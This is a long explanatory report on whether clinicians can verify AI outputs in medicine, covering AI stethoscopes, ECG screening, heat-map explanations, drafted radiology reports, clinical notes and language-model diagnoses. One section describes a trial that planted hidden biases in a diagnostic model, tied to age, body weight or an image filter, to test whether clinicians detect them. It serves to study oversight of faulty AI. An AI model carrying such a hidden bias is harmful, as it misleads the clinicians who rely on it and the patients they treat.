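| | Ordinary listening | AI stethoscope |
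|---|---|---|
| Cases found, out of 30 | 14 | 28 |
| False alarms | 43 | 127 |
| Ultrasounds | 57 | 155 |

The AI finds 14 more cases at the cost of 98 more ultrasounds, or about seven for each extra case. For any prevalence p, the calculation is:

extra ultrasounds per extra case = 1 + (0.956 − 0.869) / (0.923 − 0.462) × (1 − p) / p

The 1 is the ultrasound that confirms the extra case, and the rest are false alarms. The result is fewer than three ultrasounds at a prevalence of 10% and about 20 at 1%. An AI stethoscope is therefore much easier to justify for 80-year-olds with symptoms than for everyone over 50.

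The sensitivities come from very few patients. In *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, Hinze quotes Dannii Dougherty of Australia's National Heart Foundation, who points out that only 13 patients had audible valve disease. The AI found 12 of them and the clinicians found six. If the AI had found ten and the clinicians eight, each extra case would take 19 ultrasounds to find at 3% prevalence. Dougherty also notes that study coordinators, not GPs, operated the device, and that several of the researchers were current or former employees of its maker.

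*Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* reports that GPs listening in the ordinary way have a sensitivity of 44% for significant valve disease, close to the study's figure, but a specificity of only 69%. If they referred everyone they suspected, they would send 314 of the 1,000 patients for an ultrasound, about twice as many as the AI, and still find less disease. In practice, GPs probably don't refer every patient whose murmur (the sound of turbulent blood flow) is doubtful.

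In the 357-patient study, the reference standard included murmurs that people could hear on the recordings, so a doctor who doubted the AI could in principle replay the sound. *Development and validation of AI-Enhanced auscultation for valvular heart disease screening* describes a newer network trained on ultrasound results instead of murmurs, using recordings from 1,767 British patients. The network detected 98% of severe aortic stenosis and 94% of severe leakage of the mitral valve. But because it doesn't depend on a murmur, a doctor who replays the recording and hears none can no longer treat that as evidence against the result.

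### The comparison with laboratory tests

Doctors act on blood tests every day without being able to check them by eye, because blood with a dangerous potassium level looks like any other blood. Perhaps they could act on a software report of a weak heart in the same way. Krieger (2026), in *Clinical cognition in the age of cardiovascular AI*, likens AI to biomarkers, such as substances measured in blood, because both change what clinicians can perceive.

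I think the comparison is good, but it sets a demanding standard. Before a laboratory introduces a potassium test, it compares the results with those of an established method and finds out what can distort them. For example, red blood cells that burst in the tube release potassium, so modern analysers also measure how red the fluid is. Staff regularly run control samples with known potassium levels, and hold back patients' results if the control readings fall outside set limits. Several times a year, an outside organisation sends samples without disclosing their potassium levels and compares the laboratory's results with those of others. A doctor who still doubts a result can send a second tube of blood.

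Few ECG models have come close to this. Bollmann and colleagues cite a study that tried to test 51 published models for detecting a weak heart but could obtain only four. Those four did worse on patients with atrial fibrillation or an unusually wide QRS complex. Krieger argues that a developer's validation doesn't establish that a model is safe at a particular hospital, and calls for local testing, monitoring for declining accuracy, and rules for when to retrain or retire a model.

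Johnson and colleagues also support their argument that AI can replace technicians by citing benchmarks for a blood test. The test is used to rule out serious heart trouble with a single measurement of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. At least 99% of negative results and at least 70% of positive results should be correct. DeepRhythmAI reached 99.9% and 71.3%. The technicians also met both benchmarks, with 99.1% and 82.7%, although they missed a fifth of the serious arrhythmias. As with screening mammograms, a high share of correct negatives is easy to reach when disease is rare, so the case for the AI depends on its sensitivity.

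Quality control is also harder to copy than it looks. A hospital could run the same old tracings through its software every morning to detect a faulty installation or an unannounced update. The test wouldn't reveal that the hospital had bought different ECG machines or begun to treat different patients, because unchanged software gives the same answers to the same files. Repeating a patient's ECG may correct for a loose electrode, but a model that is wrong about that kind of heart will probably be wrong again.

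To notice such changes, the hospital needs to compare recent tracings from its own patients with their ultrasound results. Ultrasounds of flagged patients show how many alarms are false. To estimate misses, the hospital would have to scan a random sample of patients whom the software passed. In the four-system test that Bollmann and colleagues review, 98.4% of negative results were correct, so 500 such ultrasounds would find about eight weak hearts. Eight cases would give only a rough estimate, and 500 extra ultrasounds is a lot when the 6,840 patients in the alert group in Taiwan had fewer than 1,200 in a month for all reasons. The hospital could use ultrasounds that unflagged patients have anyway, but doctors order those for patients they are worried about, so the software would seem to miss more weak hearts than it does.

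## Acute respiratory failure: whether an explanation makes a diagnosis checkable

A patient in acute respiratory failure suddenly cannot breathe well enough to supply the body with oxygen. The common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics (drugs that make the body shed fluid) and COPD with steroids. The three conditions look alike at the bedside, and a patient can have more than one, so doctors often choose the wrong treatment.

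Software can estimate the probability of each cause, but a bare probability gives the doctor nothing to check. Developers often add an explanation, usually a heat map of the X-ray. The FDA has encouraged this by asking for software whose logic clinicians can review, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In a trial published in JAMA in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at Michigan tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice a faulty model.

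### A model with a planted bias

The trial's 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. They read descriptions of real patients, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each of the three causes was. They diagnosed two patients unaided, to set a baseline, and six with a model's estimates. The model was reasonably accurate for three of those six, and the researchers had deliberately biased it for the other three.

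Each participant saw only one of three versions of the bias. The trial's registration, copied in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes all three. One model gave a high probability of pneumonia to every patient aged 80 or over. Another gave a high probability of heart failure to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more. The third gave a high probability of COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Half of the participants also saw heat maps.

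AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the accuracy in each condition:

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Accurate model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

Clinicians working unaided made 27 errors in every 100 diagnoses, and the biased model added about 11 more. Showing them the heat map removed about two of those 11, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The heat map didn't protect clinicians from the biased model, but it also didn't make them follow the model more closely, which some researchers had feared explanations might do.

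The participants read case descriptions and could not examine patients, which may have made them rely on the model more than they would on a ward. But according to an editorial that AuntMinnie quotes, the time pressure of real work is likely to make such errors worse.

### Why the heat map raised no alarm

For patients over 80, the heat maps highlighted features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age, not infection. Someone who knew about the planted bias would have recognised it from this. But on a chest X-ray the ribs lie across the lungs, so a coloured patch over a rib also covers lung. The map shows which area influenced the model's output but not which feature in that area did, so a clinician who expects pneumonia there can easily take the patch as confirmation.

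Few clinicians had reason to look for anything else. AuntMinnie reports that two-thirds of them did not know AI could be systematically biased against some groups of patients. The filter would have been even harder to notice, because it altered the whole image and no single region could reveal it.

Even if a clinician realises that the model is responding to old bones, they learn only that its answer has a bad basis. An 85-year-old with thin bones can still have pneumonia. To find out whether the patient does, the clinician has to go back to the symptoms, blood tests and X-ray, which amounts to making the diagnosis unaided.

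According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers suggested that clinicians might need more training with explanations and that text might work better than images. Training could teach clinicians to suspect a highlighted patch over the ribs, but they would not learn from it whether a particular patient has pneumonia.

Heat maps have also added little to more ordinary software. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain MRIs. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Results for explanations in general are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counts 13 studies that measured how explanations affected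 performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. The count includes anything that researchers intended as an explanation, so it doesn't separate displays that a doctor can check from those that a doctor can't.

### Explaining the model or verifying the answer

That distinction is the core of Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help only by making answers easier to verify. A heat map mostly describes how the software arrived at its answer. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, it hardly matters whether the explanation is faithful, meaning true to how the software reached its answer. A printout of every number inside a large model would be perfectly faithful but useless for checking the answer. A passage from a trusted source can settle a factual question even if the software found the passage only after answering.

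Map colouring, like their maze with the drawn path, can be much easier to check than to solve. Deciding whether three colours are enough to make neighbouring regions always differ can take a very long search, but checking a finished map only requires looking at each border once.

Even a poor tool can be useful if people can check its answers easily and reliably. Fok and Weld imagine software that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. A person who is right 80% of the time alone would accept the software's correct answers and work out the rest, so they would be right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of cases. This is the formula from Huang and colleagues' model with a detection rate of 100%. By contrast, the Michigan clinicians had a tool that was often useful, but they had no easy way to tell when it wasn't.

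Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the maze idea on people recruited online. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the named exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

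The path made people less likely to accept wrong answers only in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). It made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25, presumably because solving them took little more work than checking the path. In further experiments, explanations that were easier to follow reduced misplaced trust more, and so did higher pay for correct answers. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it, as Huang and colleagues assumed clinicians do.

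These mazes were a favorable test for explanations, however, because Vasconcelos and colleagues made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible sign of its error. A heat map has nothing like a maze wall to reveal a mistake.

Fok and Weld also think that most real tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. Some answers depend on weighing all the evidence together. If software calls a film review positive and highlights its compliments, the reader still has to read the rest to learn that the critic hated the film. Other answers depend partly on chance, so no evidence available today can confirm them. But verification is a matter of degree, and Fok and Weld expect that an explanation showing all but the last tenth of a path would still save a person enough work to be useful.

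### What would a drawn path be in medicine?

A doctor can largely check software's outline of the heart's main chamber, because the wall it should follow is visible on the image. It is hard to think of an equivalent for acute respiratory failure. Software could outline a white patch on the lung, and a doctor could confirm that the patch is there, but the outline would not show whether it might be pus from pneumonia or fluid from a failing heart.

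The software could instead list facts from the patient's record, such as swollen legs, a raised BNP and a weak heart on last year's ultrasound. A doctor could verify each of these in seconds. Together they make heart failure likely, but they don't exclude pneumonia, which the patient may also have. To check the whole answer, the doctor would need evidence for and against all three causes. Even researchers with the complete record have no single fact that settles the diagnosis. In a later study, the Michigan team used the judgment of several physicians, who had reviewed each patient's chart afterwards, as its reference standard.

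Some explanations make only part of an answer checkable. Cancer staging, for example, means finding the tumours on a scan and then applying rules about their size and spread. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), one kind of explanation let radiologists verify individual tumours but not the logic used to get from the tumours to a stage. The radiologists most trusted the kind that resembled their own reasoning. Their trust is a poor guide to whether an explanation helps them catch errors, because a wrong answer can also come with familiar reasoning.

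### Comparison images

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested a display they had designed for verification. When the AI names a condition on a chest X-ray, the software retrieves four other X-rays on which physicians have confirmed that condition. The doctor can then judge whether the new X-ray looks like them.

The experiment had 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each read 12 films: three with the comparison images, three with a heat map, three with only the AI's diagnosis and three with no AI. The researchers chose the films so that the AI was right on two-thirds of them. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

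| | AI right | AI wrong | All films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison images | 69% | 27% | 55% |
| Heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| AI diagnosis only | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |

Solomon and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70% with comparison images, but that figure covers only films the AI diagnosed correctly. Accuracy on those films was five points higher than with the diagnosis alone, but each figure is uncertain by about 12 points either way, so the difference could be chance. The comparison images made no difference on the films the AI got wrong, which are the ones that test whether the images help doctors catch its errors.

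This may be because the software retrieves examples only of the condition the AI has identified. If the AI wrongly identifies fluid around the lung, the doctor sees four films with fluid and looks for a resemblance, which is easy to find on a blurred film. Also showing four examples of a competing diagnosis might work better, but this wasn't tested in the experiment.

The similar scores in the "AI wrong" column can't show whether physicians fell back on their own expertise when the AI erred, though Solomon and colleagues take them as a sign that physicians did. Physicians got three-quarters of these films wrong even without AI, so some may have replaced their own wrong answer with the AI's and scored the same.

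The comparison images did seem to help physicians who were unsure. Among low-confidence answers, about 30% were right with comparison images, 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with a heat map. But each display had only about 200 answers, and only a fraction of those were low-confidence. The researchers also didn't report how long physicians spent on the extra images.

### Explanations in words

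Language models can explain a diagnosis in text, which the Michigan team had suggested might work better than images. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats of output from GPT-4, an OpenAI model that much stronger ones have since replaced. In the randomized experiment, 101 American radiologists reviewed 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. Each of the other groups saw one format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

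| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses they followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors. The figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses far less often with the reasoning than with the list, but about as often as with the diagnosis alone.

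Part of the gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning brought no significant benefit. They object that this leaves out the cases where AI support mattered most. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether the model was right, still favoured the reasoning. With 23 radiologists in the reasoning group and only four wrong diagnoses for them to catch, the experiment can't settle whether the reasoning made errors easier to see.

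The list of five diagnoses did surprisingly badly, given that doctors routinely consider several. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists treat the list as complete and don't look for a sixth. Naming the alternatives is also less useful than giving doctors the evidence to choose between them.

### Hiding the wrong answers

If clinicians can't spot wrong predictions, the software could withhold those likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians and the same three causes of respiratory failure. Where the model's predictions were mostly wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without seeing them and 50% of the time when they saw them. A third condition replaced these predictions with a message that the model was leaving the decision to the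 clinician.

Withholding the predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left more patients without a treatment they needed than they did without AI. They had all ticked a box to confirm that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Some apparently still took a withheld prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, much as readers of mammograms took a missing mark as reassurance. The effect was strongest among clinicians who had never used AI in practice. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

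The experiment also favored the software, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. In a hospital, the software would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and it would show some of the wrong ones.

### Other uses for explanations

Fok and Weld apply their theory only to decisions about single cases. They accept that explanations can help people find faults in a model, meet legal requirements or learn something new about a task. Finding faults has the best support of these uses.

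*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicted which intensive-care patients would die. Inspecting the model showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. Staff presumably call a priest when they expect a death, so the model's predictions partly reflected their judgment and could go wrong wherever such visits followed a different pattern. The people who noticed this were studying the model as a whole, with no patient waiting. They also saw the predictor named, whereas the Michigan clinicians saw a coloured patch.

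*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends this kind of review across many patients. If age, sex or race has an unexpectedly large influence on a model's predictions, the model may be biased. This warrants investigation but doesn't prove bias, since age does affect the risk of many diseases. The checklist also suggests comparing the features that drove correct and incorrect predictions, but notes that the same features may appear in both.

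A review of this kind would probably have exposed the jump in the Michigan pneumonia model's scores at age 80, but an auditor could have found it without any explanation by plotting the scores against age. The COPD model is a better argument for explanations, because hardly anyone would think to sort X-rays by the filter applied to them. An explanation that hints at something odd about the images gives the auditor a reason to test for it.

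The case for using explanations to contest decisions rests more on law and principle. Fok and Weld cite the European Union's data protection regulation, which they say gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. If software rates a patient as high-risk because the record gives an age of 85 instead of 58, an explanation that names age as the main reason could lead the patient or the doctor to the mistake. The explanation has to be faithful here, because someone disputing a decision needs to know what really produced it. But a right to an explanation doesn't guarantee that people can use it to get errors corrected.

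If software detects a pattern that doctors miss, and its explanation shows the pattern clearly, doctors could in principle learn to look for it themselves in later patients. The experiments with heat maps, comparison images and written reasoning don't test this, because they measured how well clinicians did while the AI's output was on the screen. To test learning, researchers would have to take the software away and see whether clinicians who had seen explanations diagnosed new patients better than those who had seen only the answers.

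## Draft radiology reports: whether editing is cheaper than writing

A radiologist's report has two main parts: the findings, which describe the images, and the impression, a short conclusion for the doctor who ordered the scan. Software can now draft such reports from the images, so the radiologist edits a report instead of dictating one. A better draft needs fewer corrections, but the radiologist still has to search the images for anything it leaves out, and that search takes just as long however good the draft is.

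### From image to draft

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, describe a program that drafts reports on plain X-rays of any part of the body at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals in the Chicago area. The program places a patient's new X-rays and an earlier one side by side in a single square picture. A neural network turns the picture into numbers that represent its visual content. A small language model then writes the report from those numbers, the type of X-ray, the reason for it and the name of the radiologist who will sign the report. The whole process takes about three seconds.

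Suppose the draft for a chest X-ray is "Small left pleural effusion. Heart size normal. No pneumothorax." The radiologist can confirm the effusion, which is fluid around the lung, by looking at the bottom of the left lung, and the heart size by glancing at the heart. A pneumothorax, air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall, may appear only as a thin line along the edge of either lung, so the radiologist has to follow both edges to rule it out. If the software also missed a broken rib, nothing in the draft would prompt the radiologist to check the ribs.

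A draft that misses a finding can therefore wrongly reassure the reader that it is absent. The Northwestern researchers also tested whether the drafts could be used to pick out X-rays with an urgent, unexpected pneumothorax. Radiologists' final reports contained 33 such cases, and the system had flagged 24 of them. In the other nine, the drafts stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. These were hard cases, since the radiologists had described eight of these nine as small, suspected or uncertain, but they had still notified the patients' doctors.

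*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviews 101 studies of software that drafts medical reports. In one of them, Hong and colleagues asked readers to judge unedited AI reports on chest X-rays. The readers found a missed abnormality in 18.5% of their assessments of AI reports, compared with 17.8% for radiologists' reports, and a false alarm in 11.3%, compared with 9.7%. The software was nearly as good as the radiologists, but a radiologist who therefore stopped searching the X-rays would let through a missed finding in almost one report in five.

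A simple calculation shows where the savings can come from. Let S be the time a radiologist needs to search the images, W the time to dictate a report, K the extra time to confirm what is in the draft, n the number of errors to correct and f the time each correction takes. Then:

time to write = S + W

time to edit = S + K + n · f

Editing a draft report saves the time it would take to dictate one, minus the time spent confirming the draft and correcting its errors. Search time doesn't affect the saving if the radiologist searches the images equally long either way. If dictation takes 60 seconds, confirmation 15 and each correction 15, a perfect draft saves 45 seconds and a draft with three errors saves nothing. No draft can save more than the 60 seconds of dictation unless the radiologist spends less time searching.

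### Half a minute per report

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues at Northwestern compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists wrote using drafts to the same number that those radiologists wrote shortly before they started using drafts. The average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds. The saving of 29 seconds is uncertain by about 21 seconds either way, but it didn't depend on any single radiologist.

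The radiologists made 31 word changes for every 100 words in the draft for a typical chest X-ray, and 63 for other X-rays, but the study found no clear difference in time saved between the two kinds of X-ray. Many of the changes may have been matters of style, which take little thought, or whole sentences that the radiologist replaced at once. The number of words changed is therefore a poor guide to how much effort the editing took.

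The study wasn't randomized. Radiologists opened the draft by selecting a template, so they may have used it more on easy films. There was no sign of a general speedup in reporting among a comparison group of colleagues who didn't use the drafts. The times also don't show whether the radiologists saved the 29 seconds on dictation or on searching.

If radiologists searched less when they had drafts, they should have missed more. To test this, the researchers had other radiologists review 800 of the reports, half of them written with drafts, without knowing which were which. The reviewers found no difference in accuracy or omissions. This is evidence against a large effect, but a smaller one could have gone undetected. If drafts had raised the share of reports with a serious error from 3% to 5%, the expected number would have been 12 among the 400 reports written without drafts and 20 among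 the 400 written with them, a gap that chance could easily produce. The reviewers also disagreed with each other on nearly four reports in ten.

A second measure, which covered all the reports, was how often radiologists later added a correction. They corrected 17 reports written with drafts (about 0.14%) and 16 written without (about 0.13%). But a radiologist corrects a signed report only if someone notices the mistake, and a missed small nodule may not be noticed for years.

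### Aidoc's study of First Read

Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reported a much larger evaluation in December 2026. The article reprints a November 30 announcement by Aidoc, which develops First Read, so the figures come from a company with an interest in the result. Aidoc calls the study preliminary, and First Read is still investigational. In June, Aidoc (2026) announced that the FDA had given the chest X-ray version Breakthrough Device Designation, which speeds up the agency's review but isn't an approval.

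The study covered more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. Independent specialists rated the signed reports without knowing which radiologists had used First Read:

| | With First Read | Without |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewers agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: clinically significant disagreement | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewers agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: clinically significant disagreement | 3.3% | 4.8% |

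By the reviewers' judgment, radiologists using First Read would make about 20 fewer significant errors per 1,000 CT reports, leaving 24. The likely reason is that a draft can include something the radiologist would have overlooked, as a second reader might. The estimate depends on the scans read with and without First Read being similar. If radiologists used First Read more on simple scans, their reports would have fewer errors even if the drafts didn't help.

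These percentages don't show how well the radiologists checked the drafts. A drop of 20 errors per 1,000 could mean that the drafts prevented 20 and caused none, or that they prevented 30 and caused 10. To find out which, the researchers would have to compare each draft with the final report and count the draft errors that the radiologist left in. The percentages also measure accuracy, not time, so they can't show whether editing was faster than writing.

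Counting later corrections may be a poor way to measure safety. Aidoc's reviewers found a significant problem in 4.8% of the chest X-ray reports written without First Read, about 36 times the share of reports that Northwestern's radiologists later corrected. The hospitals, X-rays and definitions of an error differ, but such a wide gap suggests that most errors in signed reports are never corrected.

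Drafts also seem to help less experienced readers. In the prospective study *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists reported separately on each patient's X-ray, one of them starting from an AI draft. The reports that began as drafts scored an average of 4.36 for quality, against 4.12 for the others, and 4.30 against 4.14 for agreement. Because both kinds of report covered the same patients, easier films can't explain the difference. A senior radiologist revised the reports before anyone used them for care, a protection patients would lose if a hospital let juniors sign edited drafts alone.

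### Did corrections use up the time saved?

Yesil (2026) wrote in the October post *AI medical reports increase doctor editing workloads* that clinicians use the time they save to correct the software's mistakes. The post summarizes the review by Huang, Zhu and Ni, and its claim combines two unrelated studies from that review.

In the first, by Wang and colleagues, AI assistance cut the time to read a brain MRI from 61 to 53 seconds. In the second, by Serapio and colleagues, radiologists editing draft impressions spent 18.3 seconds and changed 12.3 words when a language model had written the draft, against 12.2 seconds and 5.7 words for the comparison. The two studies involved different tools and tasks, so the six extra seconds in the second can't be subtracted from the eight saved in the first, although Yesil presents the second result as if it cancelled those savings.

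In the second study's comparison, radiologists changed 5.7 words, so they were apparently editing an impression that another radiologist had already written. If so, the result shows that a model's impression needed more correction than a colleague's, but not that correcting it took longer than writing one from scratch.

| Study | Task | Comparison | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues | Reporting X-rays in routine care | 189 seconds | 160 seconds |
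| Wang and colleagues | Reading brain MRI | 61 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Serapio and colleagues | Editing an impression | 12.2 seconds | 18.3 seconds |

The type of scan probably accounts for some of the variation. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, a neuroradiologist with 25 years' experience reported on 30 cases in 43 minutes without AI and 28 minutes with it, or 35% less time. A brain tumour takes many words to describe, so there is more dictation to save. A radiologist who knows that every case concerns a tumour also has less reason to search for other conditions than one who reads whatever arrives that day. An impression, by contrast, is a few sentences long and takes seconds to dictate, so even one or two corrections can use up the time saved.

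The error rate of the drafts also matters, but few studies report it in a usable form. Huang, Zhu and Ni judged none of the 101 studies to be at low risk of bias. Only five were prospective or took place in real clinical work. Nearly all of the 68 that tested software on past cases accounted poorly for failed or unusable drafts. A radiologist who gets an unusable draft has to read it and then write the report anyway, so leaving those cases out makes editing look like less work than it is.

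For plain X-rays, the best evidence therefore suggests that editing a draft saves a modest amount of time, but that evidence comes from one hospital group. The October claim lacks support from any study that measured both the time saved and the time lost on the same reports.

### Errors in the text and errors in the image

Some mistakes in a report are visible without the scan. If the findings describe a fracture of the left wrist and the impression mentions the right wrist, one of them is wrong. *RadCLARE*, which presents a program for detecting errors in reports, lists confusion of left and right, wrong units of measurement and spelling mistakes among the common errors, and warns that they can lead to unnecessary or inappropriate treatment.

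Language models find such errors quickly. *AI Spotters Catch Radiology Text Errors in Seconds* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a test on 95,582 past reports, of which 4.6% contained at least one error of this kind. The open model Qwen3 detected 99% of the faulty reports and passed 99% of the others. Its combined score for sensitivity and the share of correct alerts implies that about nine in ten of its alerts were right. It took 5.8 seconds per report, while radiologists took 56 to 68 seconds. On a smaller set of difficult reports, it found and correctly classified 96% of the errors, while the radiologists did so for between 45% and 67%.

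The comparison was somewhat unfair to the radiologists, who normally have the images and the patient's history. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, the source of these figures, acknowledges that the radiologists were given neither and that the software can't detect errors that require looking at the scan.

That limit is easy to underestimate because software can catch a mistake in one report and miss the same mistake in another. If a report places a fracture on the left in one sentence and on the right in another, software can catch the contradiction. If the report places the fracture on the left throughout but the X-ray shows it on the right, the software finds no contradiction to flag. It also doesn't detect when a report leaves out a lung nodule.

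Text-checking software can still help a hospital. It proofreads a report in a few seconds, which leaves the radiologist more time for the images. But the absence of an alert may reassure a radiologist too much, as the absence of marks on mammograms did. The researchers suggest that future software should examine the images along with the text. Such a program could look for omissions, but it would in effect be repeating the diagnosis, and if it shared the drafting software's weaknesses, it would overlook the same nodules.

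### Clinical notes: when the source is a conversation or a record

Doctors also use software to draft notes and letters. To draft a consultation note, a program records the conversation and summarises it. The doctor who checks the note has an advantage over a radiologist checking a draft report, because the doctor took part in the conversation and already knows most of what the note should contain.

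The review *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review probably worked partly because such errors can be obvious. A misheard drug name, for example, often makes no sense in its sentence. Omissions are harder to spot, even for a doctor who was in the room, because the doctor has to remember what is missing. Editing also takes time. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes on each draft.

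A discharge summary covers days or weeks of care by many people, so the doctor who signs it can't rely on memory. They can trace each statement to the patient's record, with help from software such as VeriFact, a program described in the journal NEJM AI that compares the statements in a generated text with the record. This is a better check than proofreading because it can expose a fluent, consistent statement that the record doesn't support. It can't correct an error already in the record, though.

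This comparison also misses omissions. To find them, a program would have to go through the record and identify which facts matter enough to the next doctor to belong in the summary, and most don't. This is a serious gap. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) cites a blinded comparison of 100 discharge summaries in which those written by a language model matched the physicians' in overall quality but contained more errors, mostly omissions.

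Stoiacovici and colleagues also asked staff at a Romanian hospital how they check such texts. Of 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists, 56 used AI for documents at least once a week, mostly ChatGPT for letters and discharge summaries. They estimated that, on average, they checked 70% of the outputs line by line before adding them to the record, so about three in ten went in without a full check. Nearly two-thirds of the 56 had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care.

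The 70% is self-reported, and the true figure may well be lower. Users who trusted AI more checked less, though the correlation was moderate (−0.31). Trust may lead people to skip checks, but skipping checks may also preserve their trust, because they don't see the errors that checking would have revealed.

Even a conscientious reviewer may be unable to check everything. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) consider newborns' discharge from hospital in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*. Whether a baby is ready to go home depends on the medical record, what nurses have seen at the bedside and how well the parents have learned to care for the child. A doctor reviewing a draft summary can compare a drug dose with the prescription. But if the draft includes "parents confident with tube feeding", the doctor may have to find the nurse who taught them.

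Atiku and colleagues use the term "oversight asymmetry" for cases where someone has to verify a text without enough knowledge, time or authority. They developed the idea from 64 Reddit discussions, mostly among nurses and other health workers, and didn't observe any hospital that uses AI for discharges. Only a few of the discussions dealt with AI documentation. In those, people said that drafting was faster but that they still checked the drafts against sources, and some had to reconstruct clinical reasoning that the AI had left out.

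Another worry in the discussions was that managers would expect savings and add work before anyone had measured how much checking remained. Official guidance gives clinicians little protection against this. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents relevant to AI note-taking and found that those dealing with it directly rely on the clinician's review as the main safeguard. But the guidance doesn't define how thorough the review should be or reserve time for it.

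Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues estimate that drafts would save enough time at Northwestern to reduce the shifts needed to cover the work from about 79 to 67. If a hospital cut its shifts accordingly, radiologists would be given 160 seconds per report, and any who spent longer searching a film would fall behind.

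## Diagnoses proposed by language models: checking an argument

A doctor can paste a patient's record into a language model and ask what is wrong. The answer is usually a short argument from facts about the patient to a diagnosis. The doctor can confirm some of it in seconds, but checking the step from the facts to the diagnosis can take as long as making a diagnosis. The practice is already common. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use language models.

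### One answer, taken apart

Suppose a 62-year-old man has been breathless for two days, with a sharp pain in the right side of his chest when he breathes in. His temperature is 37.6 °C and his pulse is 108. A blood test shows slightly raised white cells, and an X-ray shows a small white patch at the base of the right lung. His record also lists a knee replacement three weeks ago. A model generates this argument: "The patient has a fever, raised white cells and a patch on the right lung. Pneumonia often causes pain on breathing in. Pneumonia is therefore the most likely diagnosis."

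| Part of the answer | Example | How to check it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts copied from the record | Fever, white cells, patch | Compare with the record | Seconds each |
| Medical claim | Pneumonia often causes this pain | Memory or a reference work | Seconds to minutes |
| Inference | Pneumonia is most likely | Weigh the findings against other diagnoses | Close to a full diagnosis |
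| Possibility left out | A blood clot in the lung | Read the whole record and list the possible causes | A full diagnosis, perhaps a scan |

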